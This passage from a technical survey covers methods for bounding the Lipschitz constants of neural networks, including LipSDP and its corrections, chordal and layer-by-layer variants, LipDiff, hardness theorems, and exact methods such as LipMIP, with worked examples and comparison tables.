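The table lists the tightest slope limits for several activation functions. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, here 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid is a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. Softmax turns a whole vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, so it has a Lipschitz constant but no separate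 slope for each entry.

| Activation function | Smallest slope | Largest slope | Lipschitz constant | Straight pieces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Tanh | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | no |
| SiLU | −0.0998 | 1.0998 | 1.0998 | no |
| GELU | −0.1289 | 1.1289 | 1.1289 | no |
| Softmax | – | – | 1/2 | no |

The constants agree with the corrected table by Luo and colleagues, who proved the less obvious ones and checked their results by searching numerically for the steepest slope. The smallest slopes of SiLU and GELU follow from a symmetry in those proofs: the slope at −x is 1 minus the slope at x. GELU is steepest at x = √2, where its slope is 1.1289, so its slope at −√2 is −0.1289. It therefore decreases over part of its domain, although people often describe it as a smooth version of ReLU.

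Luo and colleagues correct the Lipschitz constant of softmax from 1 to 1/2. At an output p, the amount softmax stretches a unit vector v along v's own direction equals the variance of v's entries under the probabilities p. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, which gives 1/2. The stretching comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 as two entries of p each approach probability 1/2.

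### What each method requires

The product bound needs only a finite Lipschitz constant for each activation function, so it applies to every function in the table. However, the certifier must use the right constant. GELU's is 1.1289, so 24 GELU layers multiply the bound by 1.1289²⁴, or about 18. Treating GELU as 1-Lipschitz would omit that factor and leave the resulting bound unproven.

The certifier can handle functions of unbounded slope, such as x², only if it can prove from the pixel range and the earlier weights that their inputs stay within fixed limits. Attention layers generally have the same problem because they multiply several quantities that depend on the network's input.

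LipSDP is stricter and requires each activation function to act on one neuron at a time and be slope-restricted. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, also assume that the lower slope bound α is not negative. GELU and SiLU do not meet this definition, although Fazlyab and colleagues write that all activation functions used in deep learning do. For a network with a single GELU unit and weights of 1, LipSDP with slopes from 0 to 1 returns a bound of 1, which is below the true constant of 1.1289.

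LipSDP can use GELU's actual slope limits because its slope restriction, (s − α)(s − β) ≤ 0, holds for every s between α and β, whatever their signs. Here s is the slope between two points on the activation function. If the program treats each neuron separately, the rest of the proof does not depend on the sign of α either. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) states the condition without requiring α to be positive or zero. It also reports that ECLipsE, an earlier and faster relative of LipSDP, could not handle leaky ReLU or SiLU, so a variant built for speed may accept fewer functions than the original.

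Activation functions that sort neurons' values violate the assumption that each neuron's output depends only on its own input. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups of equal size and sorts each group in ascending order. MaxMin, which some papers call MinMax, is GroupSort with groups of two. As long as the order within each group stays the same, sorting only rearranges the entries of an input change and preserves its length, so GroupSort has Lipschitz constant 1. However, a single neuron's output can change when only another neuron's input does. If the inputs to a pair go from (1, 2) to (1, 0), the sorted outputs go from (1, 2) to (0, 1). The first output drops by 1 although the first input stays the same, so no finite slope can relate the two changes.

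MaxMin can be written with ReLUs, since the larger of a and b is b + ReLU(a − b) and the smaller is b − ReLU(b − a). Pauli, Havens and colleagues applied LipSDP to this version in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) and obtained a bound of √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is valid but loose. If twenty MaxMin layers were bounded separately this way, their factors would multiply to 1,024. Pauli and colleagues instead use constraints based on two properties of sorting, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and preserves the sum of each group. These constraints extend LipSDP to GroupSort, MaxMin and a related function called Householder.

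Some exact methods require the activation function to consist of straight pieces. The method of Jordan and Dimakis, for example, describes each ReLU as on or off, but a smooth curve such as tanh or GELU has no such finite list of states. As Nazarov and colleagues note, one can replace the curve with short straight lines, but the exact constant of the replacement does not necessarily bound that of the original. A line joining two points on the curve has the average slope between them, which can be lower than the steepest slope there, so the certifier would also have to bound that difference in slope.

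The phrase "certain types of activation functions" therefore still describes these exact methods well. It was accurate for LipSDP in 2019, but LipSDP can now handle GELU and SiLU with the correct slope limits, and sorting with the constraints by Pauli and colleagues. The product bound works with nearly every activation function in common use, since it excludes only functions whose slope has no limit.

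## Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming, and their cost

The product of layer norms relies only on the assumption that an activation function never enlarges a change in its input. LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, also uses the limits on the function's slope and treats all layers together by solving a semidefinite program. Such a program minimizes a linear function of some variables, subject to the constraint that a symmetric matrix M, whose entries depend linearly on those variables, satisfies vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

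In published tests on networks small enough for LipSDP, the product bound is usually 1.2 to 4 times as large as LipSDP's bound. The computation LipSDP requires grows so steeply with the number of neurons that most later research has tried to reduce it.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, with weights W₁ before the activation function and W₂ after it. If two inputs differ by d, the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by p = W₁d, the outputs of those neurons differ by some vector q, and the network's outputs differ by W₂q. The biases, which are fixed vectors added in each layer, cancel out.

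The exact value of q depends on the two inputs, so LipSDP uses only what the slope limits imply about it. For ReLU, the slope qᵢ/pᵢ of neuron i between the two points lies between 0 and 1. This means that qᵢ has the same sign as pᵢ and is no larger, which is equivalent to

qᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

For general slope limits α and β, each neuron i satisfies (qᵢ − αpᵢ)(βpᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiplying each inequality by 2tᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ 0, and adding them gives a sum that is still at least 0.

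The goal is a number ρ for which ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖². Suppose that, for some choice of the multipliers tᵢ,

‖W₂q‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ qᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and q. In the real network the sum cannot be negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. This proves that L ≤ √ρ. With p replaced by W₁d, the left-hand side is a quadratic expression in d and q, and its matrix is

```
M =  [  −ρI        W₁ᵀT       ]
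     [  TW₁    W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T     ]
```

where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The entries of M are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

For the network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a few lines of algebra replace the solver. The first layer turns d into p = (d, −d), and the second adds q₁ and q₂. With T = I and ρ = 1, the left-hand side of the inequality is

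(q₁ + q₂)² − d² + 2q₁(d − q₁) + 2q₂(−d − q₂) = −(d − q₁ + q₂)².

The negative of a square is never positive, so the condition holds and the bound is √1 = 1, which is the true constant. The product gave 2. The bound improves because the slopes are known to be nonnegative. If we knew only that each ReLU does not enlarge a change, p = (1, −1) could become q = (1, 1) and the output could change by 2. A slope between 0 and 1 rules this out, because q₂ cannot be positive when p₂ is negative. Adding the inequalities for twenty copies of the network in a row still gives a bound of 1.

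A deeper network has one set of multipliers for each hidden layer. The matrix has one block of rows for the input and one for each hidden layer, and only neighbouring blocks interact. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one choice of multipliers gives the product of the layer norms as the bound, so the bound from the best choice is never looser than that product.

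### Where the bound remains loose

LipSDP lets each neuron take any slope in its range, independently of the others. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP returns 2 because it allows both ReLUs to be on at once, which would make the output change twice as fast as the input. It cannot exclude this case because the biases do not appear in M. With biases of 1, the network becomes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has both ReLUs on between −1 and 1 and a slope of 2 there. A LipSDP bound therefore has to hold for every choice of biases, not just the network's own.

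The norm of the network with every ReLU on, ‖W_K … W₁‖, can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. In the example above, the norm is 2 and the constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower bound on the true constant. It was close to their LipSDP bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, so they conclude that those bounds almost equal the true constants. But LipSDP can never return a bound below the all-on norm, so the comparison shows that the solver found nearly the smallest bound the method allows, without showing how near that bound is to the true constant.

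*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates for one class score of a small MNIST network. The product was 9.31 and LipSDP gave 4.82, while the steepest gradient at 500,000 random inputs was 1.57. With a second hidden layer, the three figures were 17.29, 7.43 and 2.03. In each case the true constant lies between the last two figures, and random sampling probably missed the steepest places. Wang and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method that gives tighter Euclidean bounds than LipSDP.

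The bound is also specific to Euclidean distance. Fazlyab and colleagues convert it to other norms with a standard inequality. If the input is limited in the max norm, the conversion multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of inputs, although the true max-norm constant may be much smaller.

### Three variants and a correction

Fazlyab and colleagues published three versions of the program. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for each layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each neuron. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, which raises the number of unknowns to the order of n² for n neurons. It was the most accurate version in theory, but Fazlyab and colleagues described it as intractable for even modestly large networks. On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons. For 3,000 neurons,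 they took 735 and 473 seconds.

It is also wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample with two tanh neurons:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function stays within 0.085 of a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Yet LipSDP-Network certifies any positive bound, however small.

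The coupled version assumes that the difference between two neurons' changes obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron, so (q₁ − q₂)/(p₁ − p₂) must lie between α and β. In the counterexample, both neurons receive the same change, so p₁ − p₂ = 0 and the assumption forces q₁ = q₂. The two terms would then cancel and the output would not change. But the biases put the neurons on different parts of the tanh curve, so their outputs change by different amounts. The assumption also fails for ReLU. If one neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, their outputs change by 0 and 1, and the ratio is −1/0.5 = −2, which is outside the range from 0 to 1.

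Pauli and colleagues restore the theorem by requiring T to be diagonal, which leaves only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. A July 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the original, incorrect lemma for the set of allowed multipliers, so anyone who implements LipSDP from a description should check that T is diagonal.

For GroupSort and MaxMin, the sorting constraints of Pauli, Havens and colleagues replace the slope inequalities. For a group with input change p and output change q, the constraints are ‖p‖² − ‖q‖² ≥ 0 and, because sorting preserves the sum, (Σpᵢ)² − (Σqᵢ)² = 0. Both are quadratic, so a certifier can add them to the matrix with multipliers, as it does with the slope inequalities. The equation's multiplier may be negative. The sum rule can tighten the bound considerably. For example, suppose the first layer has weights (1, −1)/√2, MaxMin sorts the two values, and the last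 layer has weights (1, 1)/√2. The two sorted values sum to zero for every input, so the network is constant. The product of the norms is 1, while the sum rule gives a bound of 0.

### Why the cost explodes

M has one row and one column for each input and each hidden neuron. If the inputs and hidden neurons total 100,000, M has 10¹⁰ entries, and a dense copy in double precision (8 bytes per entry) takes 80 GB. Most entries of M are zero and need no storage, but standard interior-point solvers also use companion matrices that become dense during the computation, and they solve a large system of equations at every step.

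In practice, memory runs out much earlier than this calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues ran LipSDP with the commercial solver MOSEK on a server with 528 GB of memory. MOSEK solved a program with 1,041 rows in 55 seconds but ran out of memory on one with 4,021 rows, which came from a digit classifier with one convolutional layer and two dense ones. A dense copy of M for that larger program takes only 0.13 GB.

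The time needed to solve the semidefinite program grows just as steeply. For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each, *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) puts the number of operations on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies the work by about 16.

For a regression network that locates a camera from images of 480 by 854 pixels, a dense copy of M would take 12 TB for the 1.23 million inputs alone. If the first layer is dense, an exact change of coordinates can reduce the number of input rows to the number of neurons in that layer. This doesn't help when the first layer is convolutional, because such a layer usually has more neurons than inputs. With 64 channels at full resolution, it has 26 million neurons.

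The simplest remedy is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP-Neuron this way to bound a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes. They cut it into pieces of five layers, so no single program had more than a few hundred neurons. Multiplying the pieces' bounds ignores any cancellation between layers in different pieces, just as the product bound ignores cancellation between all layers.

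### Chordal sparsity

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation without loosening the bound. In M, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the nonzero entries form a chain of overlapping square blocks along the diagonal, each covering two consecutive layers. This pattern is called chordal, and mathematicians have proved that a matrix with it meets the condition exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that each meet the condition and each occupy a single block. A network with 50 layers and 50 neurons per layer then needs about fifty conditions on matrices with about 100 rows, instead of one condition on a matrix with 2,452 rows.

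Xue and colleagues tested their program, Chordal-LipSDP, on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons. It was much faster than LipSDP for networks deeper than about 20 layers. With ten layers or fewer it was not necessarily faster, because setting up many small conditions also takes time. The product bound took less than a tenth of a second on every network.

Their experiments also vary a parameter τ that couples nearby neurons, and the bounds fall by at least an order of magnitude as τ grows. However, this coupling relies on the faulty lemma. Xue and colleagues say in a note added after publication that, in general, only τ = 0, where T is diagonal, gives a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. The experiments are therefore evidence that valid bounds can be computed faster, but not that they can be made tighter by increasing τ.

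### One layer at a time

A certifier can also use the chain structure by computing an ellipsoid for each layer in turn. Suppose a matrix X satisfies qᵀXq ≤ ‖d‖² whenever an input change d changes a given layer's output by q. The ellipsoid qᵀXq ≤ 1 then contains every change that an input change of length 1 can cause at that layer. The certifier uses this ellipsoid and the next weight matrix to compute the next layer's ellipsoid, and repeats this until the output, where the ellipsoid's longest half-axis is the Lipschitz bound. The product of layer norms is the special case in which every ellipsoid is a ball.

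Xu and Sivaranjani prove that splitting LipSDP into such steps does not loosen the bound as long as the multipliers stay the same. Their algorithm ECLipsE gives up choosing all the multipliers jointly and picks each layer's in turn, looking only one layer ahead, by solving a semidefinite program the size of that layer. This reduces the work from the order of n⁴m⁴ to nm⁴. A second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier for each layer and computes it from a formula instead of a semidefinite program, which takes on the order of nm³ operations.

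The shortcut in ECLipsE-Fast loosens the bound for the |x| network. Because this network has only one hidden layer, ECLipsE solves the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron and returns 1, while ECLipsE-Fast returns √2. For twenty copies in a row, the true constant is still 1, but ECLipsE-Fast returns 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is still far below the product bound of 1,048,576.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table shows each bound as a fraction of the product of layer norms, and the method's running time.

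| Layers × neurons per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 100 | 0.80 in 789 s | 0.80 in 36 s | 0.90 in 0.07 s |
| 50 × 40 | 0.53 in 499 s | 0.53 in 28 s | 0.74 in 0.04 s |
| 100 × 100 | over 15 minutes | 0.61 in 189 s | 0.78 in 0.19 s |
| 50 × 1,000 | not feasible | not feasible | 0.91 in 16 s |

Where LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bounds were very close to its bounds, so looking only one layer ahead loosened them very little on these networks. With 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded the 30-minute time limit once each layer had 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast continued to a width of 1,000, or 50,000 neurons and about 49 million weights. By the cubic rule, a width of 10,000 would take it a few hours on the same laptop, so computation is no longer the main obstacle for dense networks.

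But the advantage over the product shrinks as the networks get wider. With 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound rose from 0.62 of the product at 20 neurons per layer to 0.91 at 1,000. In the same tests, the older bound by Combettes and Pesquet is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's on every network where its computation finished, so its apparent lead over all the other methods on small networks looks more like a missing factor of 2 than a better bound.

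### Better formulas for the multipliers

Syed and Hu keep the speed of ECLipsE-Fast but look for better multipliers. They show that the bound remains valid when a layer's single multiplier is c times the value ECLipsE-Fast uses, for any c between 0 and 2. For the |x| network the bound becomes √(2/c), which approaches the true value of 1 as c approaches 2. For twenty copies in a row the bound is (2/c)¹⁰, so c = 1.99 reduces it from ECLipsE-Fast's 1,024 to 1.05.

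The improvement is much smaller on real networks. On MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, c = 1.3 lowered the bound by 2 to 7%. On random networks with up to 100 layers, the same value made the bound worse. Syed and Hu know of no way to find the best c in advance, so they search for it.

They also give formulas that assign each neuron its own multiplier. One, ECLipsE-GC, replaces the largest eigenvalue with sums of absolute values along the rows of a matrix, which is faster to compute. It gave the best bounds on the deep random networks, for example 67.6 instead of 74.6 for 100 layers of 100 neurons. On the wider MNIST networks, it did worse than ECLipsE-Fast. Since every formula gives a valid bound, the certifier can compute all the bounds and keep the smallest. The largest network in these tests had 100 layers of 160 neurons. Syed and Hu still call scaling LipSDP itself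 to very large networks an open question.

### Convolutions and other layers

The fast formulas apply to plain chains of dense layers. A certifier can write out a convolution as one huge matrix, but this doesn't exploit the convolution's structure, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. In March 2024, Sulehman and Mu wrote in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that they knew of no method that accelerated the semidefinite approach well for networks that are both deep and wide.

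In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) extend the layer-by-layer method to convolutional, residual, pooling and GroupSort layers. They treat the network as a system that evolves over time, with one layer per time step, and pass a quadratic measure of change from each layer to the next. They model a convolution as a system that scans the image and stores only the earlier pixels it needs to compute the next output. With a 3 by 3 grid of weights and 64 channels in and out, this memory has 256 entries at each position regardless of image size, whereas the matrix equivalent to the convolution grows with the image.

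In exchange, the certifier must use quadratic measures of change. Some types of layer require further restrictions to make the conditions solvable, which can loosen the bound. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer apply the method to networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs. The images in both datasets are far smaller than the camera images above.

### Replacing the matrix condition with a penalty

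Wang and colleagues avoid interior-point solvers altogether. Their method, LipDiff, drops the condition on the matrix and instead adds a penalty for violating it. For a network with one output, it minimizes

ζ + w · max(0, λ),

where ζ plays the role of 2√ρ, λ is the largest eigenvalue of a slightly enlarged version of M, and w is a fixed weight. If a trial choice of the unknowns violates the condition by λ, the certifier can repair it by shifting some of them, and w is large enough to pay for this repair. Half the value of the expression is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound at every trial point, not only at the minimum. This allows ordinary gradient descent on graphics processors, and the user can stop it at any time.

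On the digit classifier for which MOSEK ran out of memory, LipDiff with exact eigenvalues lowered the bound from the product bound of 24.8 to 13.1 in about nine minutes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.3 million weights and a matrix of 22,529 rows, it lowered the bound from 35.5 to 14.8 in 46 minutes, using 60 GB of memory. Both runs started from the multipliers that reproduce the product bound. When the CIFAR-10 run started from random multipliers, the same number of steps gave a bound of 1,732 instead of 14.8.

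In the largest test, Wang and colleagues applied LipDiff separately to AlexNet's three dense layers and its last three convolutional layers, then multiplied the two results and the norms of the remaining layers together. They report a reduction of 67% for the dense layers, 18% for the convolutional layers and 73% in total. The convolutional part had a matrix of 140,609 rows, too large for an exact eigenvalue, so they estimated the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which approaches it from below. If the estimate is slightly too small, the penalty is also too small, and the resulting number may lie below the best bound LipSDP could prove. The 18% figure is therefore an estimate. The 67% figure does not have this problem if its eigenvalue was exact.

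Xu and Sivaranjani had much worse results with LipDiff. Its bound was 156 times the product of layer norms on a random network with 30 layers of 80 neurons, and 2.6 million times the product on one with 50 layers of 40 neurons. These results conflict with Wang and colleagues' claim that the bound is never worse than the product, because the run starts there. Gradient descent on a function like LipDiff's objective can increase its value, and the weight w contains products of squared layer norms, so a tiny positive eigenvalue can add an enormous penalty in a deep network. Keeping the lowest value seen during the run would prevent such results, apart from rounding errors.

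Rounding and early stopping also affect ordinary solvers, which meet the condition on M only up to a small tolerance. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers, the solver MOSEK returned 7.43 and SCS returned 7.38. Wang and colleagues do not know whether the lower figure is a valid bound. Before relying on such a number, the certifier should check the final T and ρ separately, using a proven upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of M, and raise ρ if necessary.

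### What the tighter bounds gain on large networks

Halving the bound doubles the certified radius, which helps when the product bound is only a few times too large. For large networks trained without regard to their Lipschitz constant, the gap is much larger. Reducing Scaman and Virmaux's product bound for AlexNet by 73% would still leave a bound of about ten million, and for ResNet-110 the product bound was 100 million times the local estimate. None of the valid bounds above comes close to closing such gaps, although nobody has shown that the full LipSDP program would fail to do so if it could run on these networks.

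The semidefinite program can be solved quickly for small regression networks. Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, on which the product was more than 1,100 times the steepest slope, had 20 neurons per layer. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, LipSDP-Neuron took about nine seconds on random networks of that size. Scaman and Virmaux published before LipSDP existed, so they could not report how much of the gap it closes.

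### Neural feedback controllers

Feedback control is a regression setting in which the networks can be small enough for LipSDP. A neural feedback controller reads sensor measurements and returns a command, such as a motor torque, many times a second. Each command affects the next measurements the network receives, so a small disturbance can grow each time it passes around the loop.

Fazlyab and colleagues, as well as Syed and Hu, point to the use of Lipschitz bounds to prove that a feedback loop with a neural network controller is stable. The controller's Lipschitz constant limits its gain, the factor by which it can amplify a signal. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the controller's gain times the gain of the machine it controls is below 1. If the machine has a gain of 0.15, a product bound of 9 for the controller gives 1.35, which is too high to prove stability, while a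 LipSDP bound of 5 for the same network gives 0.75, which is low enough.

A controller with 12 sensor readings and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has a matrix of only 140 rows, and a dense copy takes about 157 kB. A controller that reads camera images instead needs a matrix as large as any other image network's.

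## Exact constants and bounds for a limited input region

LipSDP does not use the biases, although they help determine which ReLUs can be on at the same time. An exact method has to find which combinations occur, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every network. Some researchers therefore accept exponential running times and compute the exact constant of small networks, while others bound the constant only for inputs near a given one.

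### What the hardness theorems establish

A ReLU network is linear, with a constant Jacobian, within each region of inputs where the same ReLUs are on. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such regions, one for each possible on-off pattern. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over these regions.

The difficulty already appears in a network that adds up its hidden neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

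where each aᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of f is the sum of the vectors aᵢ whose ReLUs are on. As Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, explain, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector z that one can make by adding up some of the aᵢ. It cannot be smaller, because a step of length 1 from the origin in the direction of z raises f by at least ‖z‖. Computing the constant therefore means finding the best of 2ⁿ subsets. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. It is hard even though f is convex and therefore easy to minimize.

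Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a two-layer network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to other norms, including the max norm and the ℓ1 norm.

Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it in the ℓ1 or max norm to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

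The argument for three layers starts with a two-layer network g for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes that output through one more ReLU. If g is never positive, the new network always returns zero and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise, the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the constant to within any factor, however large, must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the NP-hard decision problem.

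### What they imply for a trained network

If the usual conjectures hold, every fast algorithm gives a loose bound on some networks, but it may give a tight one on a particular trained network. The networks in the proofs encode combinatorial problems, such as whether a graph contains k nodes of k different colours, all connected to each other. Training is not designed to produce such networks, though nobody has proved that it avoids them. The theorems also do not rule out designing a network whose constant is easy to bound.

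The problem is already hard with one hidden layer, so depth is not the only cause. The difficulty also depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible on/off patterns. Even 1,000 ReLUs give at most 500,501 regions, which a computer can check one by one. With 12 inputs, a single hidden layer of 64 ReLUs can have about 4 trillion regions. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, all 2²⁰ patterns of 20 ReLUs can occur.

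Froese and colleagues show that listing the regions of a network with ℓ layers, width n and d inputs takes n^((ℓ−1)d) time, up to a polynomial factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d for any algorithm. For convex networks like f, the time to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 10%, is polynomial in the number of neurons but grows steeply with the number of inputs.

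### Exact algorithms

The method of Froese and colleagues lists the regions layer by layer. The switching boundaries of the first layer's ReLUs divide the input space into regions. The second layer's inputs are linear within each region, so the second layer's boundaries also divide the region along flat surfaces. The algorithm uses a linear program to discard any combination of on and off ReLUs that corresponds to no region. After the last layer, it takes the largest gradient norm over the remaining regions.

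LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's method, avoids checking most patterns individually. The user chooses a bounded region, such as a box around an image, and LipMIP computes limits on every neuron's input over that region. Each ReLU gets a variable *a*, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and linear inequalities force *a* to match the sign of the neuron's input. More inequalities describe backpropagation, in which each ReLU multiplies the gradient by its *a*. The result is a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) whose maximum is the largest gradient norm in the region. Linear inequalities can express the ℓ1 and max norms exactly, but not the Euclidean norm.

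A standard solver finds the maximum by branch and bound:

1. It lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.
2. It picks a ReLU whose a is a fraction and splits the problem into one case with a = 0 and another with a = 1.
3. It bounds each case in the same way and discards every case whose upper bound is below a gradient norm already found at a real input.
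4. It stops when the largest remaining upper bound equals the largest gradient norm found.

If the user stops the solver early, the largest remaining upper bound is still a valid Lipschitz bound. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer exact methods, including other forms of branch and bound, all of which take exponential time.

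LipMIP is exact only if the ReLUs' switching boundaries meet in a generic way. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1. But at x = 0 both ReLUs switch at once, and treating both as off gives a slope of 2. This kind of error can only make the bound too large, and Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost all weights and biases it does not occur.

They compared LipMIP with faster methods, including LipLP, which stops after the first step of branch and bound, and FastLip, which propagates bounds through the layers. They tested two kinds of network. One has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The other has 10 inputs and 70 hidden neurons and was trained on synthetic data, and its input region is the whole unit cube.

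| Method | Time, digits | Excess over exact constant, digits | Time, synthetic data | Excess over exact constant, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 2.7 s | 39% |
| Product of layer norms | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |

On the digits, the two fast local methods had smaller errors than LipSDP, which gives a global bound. On the unit cube, a much larger region, their errors were about ten times as large as LipSDP's. The two networks also differ in other ways, so region size may not fully explain this reversal.

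The number of neurons alone does not predict how long LipMIP takes. In tests by Nazarov and colleagues, again on ones and sevens, LipMIP needed 6 seconds for two hidden layers of 20 neurons but did not finish within 120 seconds for three hidden layers of 8. With five hidden layers of 8, its bound after 300 seconds was 520, while LipSDP gave a bound of 429 in 11 seconds. But on untrained networks, LipMIP handled three hidden layers of 64 neurons within a minute.

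Exact results on small networks are also useful for checking faster methods. Jordan and Dimakis found that the errors of other estimates grew during training. In one experiment, penalizing large weights, a common way to make networks smoother, produced a larger exact constant than training without a penalty. Training on adversarial examples reduced the constant the most.

### Why a small region has a smaller constant

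Consider a network with one input,

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x) + 5 ReLU(−x).

The slope of f is −6 for negative x, so its global Lipschitz constant is 6. If x varies only between 1.5 and 2.5, the first ReLU is always on, because its input stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and the third is always off, because its input stays between −2.5 and −1.5. Only the second can switch, so the slope of f is 2 − s, where s is the second ReLU's slope and lies between 0 and 1. The local constant is therefore 2, a third of the global one.

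Bounding the neurons' inputs can tighten a Lipschitz bound even when the network's input region isn't small. In an example by Kuang and colleagues, one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y). LipSDP and the product of the layer constants both give a bound of one million. But y is never negative, so the second ReLU's input is never positive and the output is always zero.

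The biases can have just as large an effect. Suppose a network adds the outputs of 50 ReLUs and subtracts those of 50 others, all of the form ReLU(x + b). If all the biases are equal, the output is always zero. If the 50 added ReLUs switch on before the others, the slope reaches 50. LipSDP's bound is at least 50 in both cases.

When the region is so small that no ReLU can switch, the network is linear throughout it, so a single evaluation of the Jacobian at the centre gives the exact local constant, which is the Jacobian's norm.

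*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) combines this local approach with semidefinite programming. Its program describes ReLU more precisely than LipSDP does, and a second program can confirm that a computed bound is exact. Both programs become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first build a smaller network that gives identical outputs near the chosen input. The network can be reduced because a ReLU that is always on or always off in that region is linear there.

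### Propagating bounds on the Jacobian

The calculation for f extends to deeper networks. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes such a method for the max norm. A forward pass bounds every neuron's input over the region. These bounds either fix a ReLU's slope at 0 or 1 or allow it to be anywhere in between. A backward pass starts from the output weights and bounds the Jacobian one layer at a time, multiplying by the slopes and the next weight matrix. For a network with one output, the Lipschitz bound is the sum of the largest absolute values that the final Jacobian entries can take.

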